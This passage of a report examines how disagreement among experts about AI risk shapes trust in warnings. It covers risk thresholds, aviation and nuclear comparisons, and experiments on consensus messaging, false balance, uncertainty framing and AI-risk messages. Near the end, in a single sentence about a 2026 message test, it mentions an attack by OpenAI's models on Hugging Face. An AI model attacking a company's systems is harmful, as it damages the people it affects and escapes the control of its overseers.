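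The two groups' estimates were more than 150 times apart on one question, but they were much closer when the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider range of disasters, including major declines in population and very low well-being. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. Because the institute changed both the period and the harm, it's unclear from the medians which change mattered more.

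A shared benchmark could help with nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks that a model makes possible this year, even if the dispute over extinction continued.

### Comparisons with aircraft and reactors

Many people judge AI risk by comparing it with risks that society already tolerates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

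A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the UK nuclear limit for the risk to a member of the public and 10,000 times the level that Koessler and colleagues call "broadly acceptable". In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, an aircraft that flew continuously for ten years would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of such a failure.

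These numbers differ in kind as well as in size. Engineers estimate an aircraft's risk of failure by testing its parts and combining their failure rates, and they can later check the estimate against millions of flights. A researcher's 10% estimate for extinction is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Axios explains that inside an AI company, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It says people outside increasingly hear the figure as a safety alarm, but offers no survey to support this. If Axios is right, these listeners misunderstand what the researcher meant, even if they believe the warning.

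This uncertainty is only a partial defence for AI developers. If an aircraft maker admitted it could not estimate the chance of a crash, regulators would not let its aircraft carry passengers, because the maker has to show that they are safe. Aviation is a poor guide to the size of AI risk, but the comparison is a fair reason to ask who should have to prove what before a company releases a new model.

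Other industries don't supply a single standard of tolerable risk either. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared companies' policies with a range for the maximum tolerable risk to society, from 0.00000001% to 0.01% a year. The top of that range is a million times the bottom. IAPS judged that Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably exceeded even the top, but it had to infer this because Anthropic had defined some of them relative to the risk without AI rather than as absolute amounts.

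### Whether to set common thresholds now

Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should decide how much risk is too much, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, and then work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit. The limit would be a risk threshold in the narrow sense, whereas companies' existing thresholds are capability thresholds. Under this proposal, companies would still base most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to test, but would have a reason for where they set each capability threshold.

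To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a regulator decides that an AI model must not raise the yearly chance of a £1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. If 20 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the total chance is about 2%. The limit allows the total to rise to 3%, so each group's chance may rise to 0.15%. The capability threshold is therefore a model that makes a typical group 50% more likely to succeed, which a developer could try to test with teams of hired attackers. If safeguards kept the model away from 16 of the groups, the other four could each reach 0.35% before the total exceeded the limit.

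A common risk threshold of this kind would let people compare companies and make it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk its newest model poses is acceptable. It would also direct money to the safeguards that reduce risk the most. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, because the public bears the harm.

The same example shows how a threshold could mislead by looking more precise than it is. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, the permitted increase for each would be only about a tenth as large, and an estimate of how many groups are trying could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but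 not determine them.

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is already becoming outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. When the law passed, this covered a handful of models. By July 2025, the Code's drafters warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute page that it could cover hundreds within a few years, although the rules were meant for the 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. Computing power is the easiest of these quantities to measure, but the number chosen was a poor proxy for danger.

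The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, and if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. Some steps would help even if people don't agree on the probability of harm. Companies could adopt the same definition of severe harm, the same baseline year and the same description of the person a model might help to cause that harm. They could also state whether a verdict means that a model has reached a threshold or only that they can't rule that out.

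Cyberattacks are the most promising candidate for a full benchmark. They happen often enough for forecasters to check their estimates against what happens, and insurers already price the losses. There is no such record for extinction, so any threshold for it would have to rest on judgement, and people who disagree now would probably disagree about the threshold too.

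## Experiments on expert disagreement outside AI

Experiments can show whether expert disagreement causes distrust, which surveys can't do. Researchers randomly assign participants to read either that experts agree or that they disagree. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any later difference in their beliefs is probably due to the message.

Most of these experiments concern climate change, vaccines or genetically modified (GM) food. They mainly test whether disagreement lowers belief, and sometimes whether it lowers support for a policy. Very few of them record what people do afterwards.

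### A typical design

A hypothetical experiment might have 900 people read an article about a chemical in drinking water. A third of them learn that 97% of toxicologists think the chemical is harmful, a third that only 60% do, and a third that it causes between 50 and 200 cancers a year. Everyone then rates how much they believe the article, trust the scientists and support a ban. The researchers compare the groups' average ratings.

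Because studies use different rating scales, researchers usually divide the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. They call the result d, or g after a small correction. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group will give the higher rating about 64% of the time when d is 0.5 and 53% of the time when d is 0.12. Chance alone would give 50%.

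### How people explain a dispute

How a dispute among experts affects people's response to a warning probably depends on why they think the experts disagree. Someone who thinks the subject is just difficult can still trust the regulator, but someone who thinks the experts are biased or incompetent has a reason to discount everything they say.

*Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey rather than an experiment. The researchers asked 342 Americans about 56 forecasts, such as whether heart disease will still be the leading cause of death in 15 years. Each person rated seven of the forecasts for how much the experts disagreed, how complex and random the subject was, and how competent and biased the experts were. The researchers then looked at which of the other ratings best predicted how much the experts seemed to disagree.

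| Group | Best predictors of perceived disagreement | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cognitive ability | Complexity, randomness, expert bias | 46% |
| Lower cognitive ability | Lack of competence | 11% |
| More self-reported knowledge of the subject | Expert bias | 25% |
| Less self-reported knowledge of the subject | Lack of competence | 20% |

Only the group with higher cognitive ability linked expert disputes to the world being complex and random, and they linked them to bias as well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were no more charitable than the rest, but they suspected bias while the rest suspected incompetence.

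The survey did not ask participants why experts disagree, so the researchers inferred these explanations. A participant could think that forecasts about politics are both disputed and biased without thinking that the bias causes the dispute. When the team analysed all participants together, 13 combinations of predictors fitted about equally well. Dieckmann and colleagues also describe a 2003 study by Johnson that asked directly about the reasons for disputes over industrial risks. It offered incompetence, self-interest and lack of scientific knowledge as reasons, and 55% of respondents chose all three, which suggests that most people don't have a single theory of expert disagreement.

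In *How people decide who is correct when groups of scientists disagree*, Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann (2023) gave 3,150 Americans information about the two sides in real disputes over dark matter, sea-level rise and marijuana. Of seven cues, four had the most influence on which side participants believed: whether a side had the majority, whether other scientists had replicated its results, the quality of its information, and its experience. The cues had the most effect for dark matter and the least for marijuana. Prior attitudes made almost no difference to participants' choices, so existing opinions about marijuana probably don't explain the weaker effect there. General mistrust of scientists moderately weakened the effect of the strongest cues.

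### Dissent and support for policy

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) varied the share of experts who agreed on an environmental question, for example 60%, 80% or 98%. Even modest dissent reduced support for the policy. This is more worrying for regulators than a finding that people ignore evenly divided experts, because few scientific questions reach 98% agreement.

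But the effect depended on trust. Gustafson and Rice (2020) report in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* that greater consensus raised support only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among those with low trust, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. They also describe an experiment by Nan and Daily (2015) in which reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. An average across a sample can hide opposite reactions like these.

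Most people learn about disputes from the news, and journalists often quote one expert from each side. Critics call this false balance when nearly all the experts are on one side. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether false balance misleads readers even when they know exactly how many experts hold each view.

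In his main experiment on policy, 402 Americans saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. Of the economists, 93% agreed with the statement on a carbon tax and 2% disagreed, while 38% agreed with the one on the minimum wage and 36% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

For the statements with a strong consensus, adding the two comments made participants think the economists agreed less. Participants were also less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the statements on which the economists were divided. Participants rated the agreement as a stronger basis for policy when the supporter's comment came first (3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the opponent's did (2.87).

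These distortions were modest. The difference in false balance's effect between high- and low-consensus issues accounted for 2% to 3% of the variation in answers not explained by other factors. Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews, in which nearly 800 people estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Adding the best and worst review made participants worse at telling well-liked films from mediocre ones (d from 0.29 to 0.59), but the average estimate for well-liked films fell by only two to five points. News readers rarely see exact counts, so false balance may mislead them more than it misled his participants.

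Stating plainly where most experts stand can help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which emphasising the broad consensus on climate change reduced the weight that readers gave to people who deny it. Koehler's participants already had that information as numbers and were still swayed, so such a statement probably only reduces the problem.

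### Ranges and conflict

People can describe the same uncertainty in different ways. If estimates of sea-level rise run from 7 to 15 centimetres, a scientist can give that range, or a journalist can write that some scientists expect 7 centimetres and others dispute it. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications, covering 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, to see whether the difference matters.

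Showing uncertainty as conflict among experts or evidence reduced belief, credibility or willingness to follow advice in 17 of the publications, and did not have a positive effect overall in any of them. Showing it as a numerical range or probability had a positive effect in seven and a negative effect in none. One plausible reason is that only conflict shows readers that someone competent thinks the claim is wrong, while a range can show that the scientists have considered the limits of their own estimate.

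This count of results gives a small study as much weight as a large one and shows little about the size of an effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled the numbers from 71 studies with 62,895 participants. The contrast looks much weaker in the pooled results. The table gives d, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

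| Outcome | Conflict | Range or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the matter is uncertain | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.56) | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.21) |
| Credibility | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) |
| Attitudes | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |
| Intention to act | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00) | 0.04 (−0.19 to 0.28) |

Conflict made people noticeably less certain, but it reduced the message's credibility barely more than a range did. Ranges did slightly worse than conflict on attitudes, although only three studies tested this. The evidence that ranges harm trust less than conflict is therefore weaker than the earlier review suggests.

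Guo and colleagues estimated the effect of conflict at −0.12 for both attitudes and intentions, with almost identical intervals. Only the effect on attitudes was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that conflict changes attitudes and not intentions, because the data are consistent with either a small effect on intentions or none.

The subject may matter as much as the form of uncertainty. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested four forms of uncertainty, including conflict among experts, on 2,247 Americans. Conflict had some negative effects when the subject was climate change, but not when it was GM food labelling or dangerous machinery. Climate change was already a partisan dispute in the United States, so participants may have needed little prompting to doubt the experts.

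*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why average effects are so small. The study compared messages that expressed uncertainty in words, and gave a reason for it, with messages that did not. It cites the contrast between ranges and conflict but did not test it. In September 2023, 601 Americans read either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they were not. In January 2024, another 1,001 read either that hurricanes had become more frequent or that they had not.

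Admitting uncertainty barely changed average trust, but it lowered trust among people who already believed what the message said and raised it among people who doubted it. In the hurricane study, trust depended strongly on participants' prior beliefs when the message sounded certain, and hardly at all when it admitted uncertainty.

Trust and belief did not always change in the same direction. Participants who thought vaccines were safe trusted the "no link" message less when it mentioned uncertainty, and they became more inclined to think there was a link. A regulator who admits uncertainty could therefore get sceptics to listen but make people already convinced of the danger slightly less sure of it.

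### The gateway belief model

If disagreement weakens belief, telling people that experts agree should strengthen it. The gateway belief model, which psychologists developed to explain opinions about climate change, describes how that could happen:

1. Someone reads a consensus message, for instance that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.
2. Her perceived consensus rises, perhaps from 70% to 90%.
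3. She becomes more convinced that climate change is real and human-caused, and more worried about it.
4. She becomes more supportive of policies to limit it.

In the model, perceived consensus is the gateway because the message contains no argument about the climate or policy, so any effect on support has to come through the earlier steps.

In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) found that reading one consensus message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. The results were similar for climate change and GM food, but too few experiments covered vaccination to draw a conclusion. Some of the rise in perceived consensus may only reflect memory, since a person who has just read that 97% of scientists agree can repeat the figure without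 believing it.

The effect on belief is about a fifth as large as the effect on perceived consensus. If the effect on policy support were in turn a fifth as large as the effect on belief, support would rise by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and researchers would need around 23,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably. The second reduction is invented for illustration, and belief may well influence support more strongly. But the example shows that an experiment can find no effect on policy support even if the model is right.

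*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports the largest international experiment on this question, with 10,527 people. The standard message, which gives the percentage of climate scientists who agree, improved the accuracy of people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action. Regulators therefore have little reason to expect that such a message alone will get people to act on a warning.

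Critics object that consensus messages may provoke reactance, or resentment at being told what to think, in some people. Rode (2022) notes that one study found that the messages reduced policy support through reactance, but that nobody had established their total effect on support. That total effect could still be positive. The design of the experiments may also exaggerate the benefit. Many researchers ask the same questions before and after the message, which invites participants to notice what has changed, and the effect on climate attitudes can disappear when researchers ask only afterward.

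Politics can also weaken the message. Druckman describes an experiment with 1,329 Americans in July 2014 in which making the science seem politicised undermined a consensus statement for nearly all partisans. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* reports that people's values influence whether they think scientists agree about climate change, nuclear waste and the carrying of concealed handguns. If so, values and perceived consensus influence each other, and a message has to compete with people's values at the model's first step.

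### A consensus message and vaccination

A Czech trial during the COVID-19 pandemic also measured behaviour. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) polled 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the approved vaccines. They then asked 2,101 members of the public to guess that share. Nine in ten guessed too low, and the most common guess was 50%.

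The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants from the public what the doctors had actually said, then asked all of them repeatedly over nine months whether they had been vaccinated. Uptake was about four percentage points higher among those who were told, and the difference lasted. If three-quarters of people would have been vaccinated anyway, four points is only about 0.09 standard deviations, no larger than a typical effect on belief. The gain is still worthwhile because the vaccine is free and the message costs almost nothing to send.

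Several conditions made the trial more likely to succeed. The public had badly underestimated a real consensus, leaving a large error to correct. The experts were doctors, whom many people know and consult. The action was free, specific and available nearby, so a small change in belief could be enough to sway someone undecided. The trial is good evidence that perceived consensus can affect behaviour in those conditions, but weaker evidence that it would do so when the precaution is expensive.

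### When two warnings conflict

The studies so far mostly concern what people believe about science, but a firm that receives two conflicting warnings must decide how to act. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* describes two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants received disaster warnings from the government, an AI system or both, and the two sources either agreed or conflicted.

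Participants trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. When both sources gave the same warning, trust and intention to take protective action rose further. When the sources conflicted, participants tended to follow the warning that rated the danger as more serious. The researchers connect this with anticipated regret, in which people imagined how they would feel if they ignored the more serious warning and it turned out to be right.

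This is some of the best evidence here that conflicting warnings can make people more cautious. It suggests that a bank facing one official warning of severe danger and another of moderate danger might prepare for the severe one. But in these experiments a government and a machine disagreed, and both warned of some danger, whereas the public dispute over AI risk includes people who say there is little to warn about. The experiments also measured what participants intended to do in imagined disasters, where they didn't have to pay for the precaution. A finance director who would also regret wasting £200,000 may be less influenced by the prospect of regretting an ignored warning.

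### What carries over to AI

The clearest difference from climate change or vaccines is that AI researchers have no comparable consensus on extinction, so an honest message would have to say that experts are divided. Its effect would depend on what readers already believed. Those who assumed that no serious researcher worries about extinction might become more worried, while those who assumed that all of them do might become less worried.

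There may be a consensus on narrower claims, although even the 72% of AI Impacts respondents who wanted more safety research fall far short of 97%. For the warnings of 2026, the relevant claim is that frontier models let attackers find and exploit flaws faster than many firms can repair them. A regulator could poll security specialists on this claim, as Bartoš and colleagues polled doctors, and publish the result whatever it was. If most specialists agreed and banks underestimated that agreement, the Czech trial would give some reason to expect that telling banks the true figure would help. Claiming a consensus without such a poll would be risky, because a single prominent dissenter could discredit the claim.

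Koehler's results suggest that the danger of false balance also depends on the claim. Quoting one worried researcher and one sceptic fairly represents the dispute over extinction, and his participants were hardly misled when opinion really was divided. But if a story about software flaws quoted the same two people, readers could mistake their dispute over extinction for a dispute over the flaws.

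The advice to use ranges applies less well to disagreement about AI risk. In many of the experiments, a range described the margin of error around one estimate. A statement that the middle half of researchers' estimates of extinction risk runs from 1% to 25% also gives a range, but it describes a disagreement, and readers may well recognise it as one. Ranges are better suited to questions such as how many hours a model needs to find a certain kind of flaw, where testers can measure repeatedly and report the spread.

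Some of the cues people use to choose a side are also hard to provide for AI. Johnson and colleagues found that replication was among the most persuasive cues, but outside researchers can't repeat a test on a model its developer hasn't released, or check results when the company withholds the data. A regulator with access to unreleased models could partly solve this problem by having two independent teams run the same test and publishing both sets of results.

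The size of the effect in real life is harder to predict than its direction. Pooled across many subjects, conflict lowers attitudes by about 0.12 standard deviations, which would leave most people's decisions unchanged. Participants usually read one short message and answered at once, whereas people hear about AI from many sources over months or years. Gustafson and Rice also excluded studies that presented uncertainty through several separate messages. Repetition could make the effect larger than in the experiments, or one more sceptic may change nothing because people already know well that experts disagree.

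The participants were also members of the public answering for themselves. A bank's board has security staff who can check a warning, lawyers who worry about ignoring it and a supervisor who may ask what was done. The experiments on climate change and vaccines don't test how a board responds to a dispute among experts, and neither would an experiment that gave ordinary citizens a consensus message about AI.

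## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Only a few experiments have given people a message about AI and measured their response. Most participants were members of the public, and most outcomes were opinions, so the evidence is mainly about belief, and almost none of it is about action.

### Consensus messages about beneficial AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, tested the gateway belief model on AI in two preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance). Messages about scientific consensus on socially beneficial AI led participants to perceive more consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. Through these beliefs and hope, the messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

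This effect was indirect, and random assignment establishes only that the message changed perceived consensus. The link between perceived consensus and support could partly run the other way, because people who like AI may assume that scientists do too.

The messages worked more through beliefs among participants who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among those who were confident that they could.

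Both experiments were about AI's benefits, so they are weak evidence about warnings. A message that experts agree on a danger would presumably have to influence people by making them worried instead of hopeful.

### A talk at Harvard

At a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded.

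Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using the bands' midpoints. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 chose the same band both times. As with the AI Impacts surveys, a median can jump when a few people near the middle change their answers.

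People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The difference between newcomers and the well informed is better supported, but attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to say they had known little beforehand.

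The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, so its answers can't represent the public's, and other people might have responded differently to the talk. The matched sample also excludes forty people who answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the results overstate its effect.

The event also had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Attendees may have felt pressure to report more worry after an hour with a worried speaker, although the polling was anonymous. Some may have changed their answer just because they were asked twice. A group that heard a different talk and answered the same questions could have shown how large these effects were. The two men who ran the event also wrote the paper, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat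 the experiment.

### Arguments with and without objections

An informal poll tested written arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

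The pollsters included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People's ratings of how compelling a message is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs.

In a small early round of the poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. This fits the idea that hearing dissent weakens a warning, but the pollsters compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to read the counterarguments. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, possibly because Soares was there to answer them.

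The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants apparently took it to mean that experts put the risk at around 5%, while the participants' own median estimate was 11% and their mean was 24%. Anyone who started above 5% and trusted the experts had reason to lower their estimate.

With about 45 people per argument, the ranking of individual arguments is unreliable. The pollsters also did little error checking, so these results are better treated as ideas to test in a proper experiment.

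### Whether extinction warnings distract from nearer dangers

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. If so, the dispute over extinction could weaken a warning about cyberattacks even among people with no view on the dispute.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether messages about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing style the same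 across groups, ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed participants' ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
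| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The only sign of distraction is the −0.42, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. The results are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect in individual readers.

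The evidence that the headlines raised concern about existential harm is a little weaker. The effect appeared on a question about how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which doesn't separate what AI could do from what it will do. When the researchers asked about the same thing on a ten-point scale in the third study, the effect was about half as large relative to the scale and was not significant after the correction.

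*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against the idea that these messages distract individuals from documented harms, but points out that funding and regulatory attention could still shift. A ministry with a limited budget may have to choose between risks even when the public worries about both. The review cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

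The experiments also left out the dispute itself, since participants in the existential group read five alarming headlines and no sceptical ones.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and company heads signed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

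*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published by Rethink Priorities in August 2023, surveyed 1,101 people and analysed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed with the statement. The survey had no comparison group. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems matter more (36%), followed by the views that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) and that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). Some thought AI would stay under human control (8.8%), and the same share mentioned its benefits.

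People who rejected a warning signed by many experts mostly disputed its content, and Rethink Priorities does not list disagreement among experts as a theme in their explanations. This is weak evidence against the idea that the public dispute among experts causes disbelief, because people often don't know what shaped their opinions. Someone who writes that AI is not yet a threat may have got that view from a sceptical professor on television.

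Many of the objections were to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. Someone who finds that comparison absurd may still support action on AI, so a warning could lose readers by including an unnecessary analogy. Rethink Priorities recommended experiments that compare messages with and without mentions of extinction and of other priorities.

### Whether the messenger matters

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI helps the environment, some read that it harms the environment, and a control group read nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to +100, and the control group averaged 8.5.

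The positive message raised this rating by about 21 points and the negative one lowered it by about 29. On a similar scale, the negative message raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. It changed beliefs more than five times as much as support for the policy, much as in the consensus experiments on climate change. Participants in all four message groups rated themselves as less well informed than the control group did, perhaps because reading the text made them realize how much they hadn't considered.

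The messenger detectably affected only one outcome, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes, this result could be due to chance. But the experiment was a weak test of messengers, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. It can't show whether people would respond differently to a regulator than to an AI company.

How a message uses experts may matter more than who delivers it. In *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, Kim (2025) gave some of 1,435 participants an article on climate change in Miami that explained how scientists had reached their conclusions, and gave others one that relied on the scientists' authority. Participants were more accepting of the article that explained the methods, but no more supportive of the policy. For AI, this favours explaining how a test of a model worked when publishing the experts' verdict on it.

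*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the most realistic of these experiments, because it measured what officials did. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. The researchers recorded whether offices clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it.

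Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had engaged with the control email, about 6.4% would have engaged with expert information and 6.7% with a story. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. Offices in states with less experience of AI engaged more.

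Clicking a link shows that a message got someone's attention, which is the first stage of uptake, but an office could open the webinar page without believing the message. According to Schiff and Schiff's blog post *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, the emails also went out in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI policy then looked bipartisan in the United States, and Schiff has since examined whether that is changing in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Legislators who now receive many emails about AI may be harder to interest.

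### Whether extinction messages mobilise people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children because warnings of extinction don't move people to act. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and, for each set, chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

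Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. This ranking is fairly solid, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential risk.

The study had no control group, so its ranking can't show that a low-ranked message fails or that the top one works. Suppose that 3% of people sign a petition after reading nothing, 5% after a message about extinction and 6% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank last even though it raised signatures by two-thirds. If none of the messages had any effect, one of them would still rank first. The study also didn't give participants anything to sign.

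The ranking of themes also depends on how well each theme's three messages were written. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to about zero. A different set of three extinction messages might have done better or worse.

In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be a poor theme for getting people to contact a representative, even though it did best in the test.

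They also draw on psychology, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers with no link to their own lives, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. They show that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 amid news of a teenager's suicide after he had used a chatbot. The search data offer some support for their case, but a search isn't a political act, and no one can observe how much interest there would have been without the statement.

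Hoes and Gilardi may already have better evidence, because they also recorded whether participants supported and signed a petition. They don't report the results in their main text, but the data are public, so other researchers could check whether reading extinction headlines made people more likely to sign than reading no headlines.

A newer test suggests that campaigners may be able to combine both kinds of message. In July and August 2026, the firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions with a dial. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) concludes that the case for safety guardrails worked with all four groups when it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the July attack by OpenAI's models on the software company Hugging Face, and then turned to catastrophe. The test had no comparison group,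 so it can't show whether the order made any difference or whether the catastrophe part added anything.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine a regulator's warning about AI with information on whether experts agree. The closest is an experiment that Zhang (2026) ran in April 2026 and published as a dataset, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Zhang assigned 635 Chinese adults to 12 groups, which differed in whether AI's risks were visible and in which of six sources, including governments, scientists and AI companies, provided the information. Participants rated the information's credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in AI and science. The experiment did not vary expert agreement, and the ratings do not measure whether participants acted on the information. With about 53 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would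 reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, several times the usual effect of conflict between experts.

An experiment that filled the gap would vary the source of a warning and what readers learn about experts, then record what they do. It could use small firms like the payroll bureau in Belfast. Each would get the same warning about AI-enabled attacks, from either the national cyber agency or a trade association. The warning would come in four versions:

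- no mention of experts
- a statement that most security specialists agree with the warning's main claim
- a statement that security specialists disagree about part of it
- a statement that they agree with the main claim, but that AI researchers disagree about human extinction

The last version matters most for the warnings of 2026. If it reduced action compared with the second version, a dispute about one danger would be making warnings about another less effective, and regulators would have good reason to separate the two dangers explicitly.

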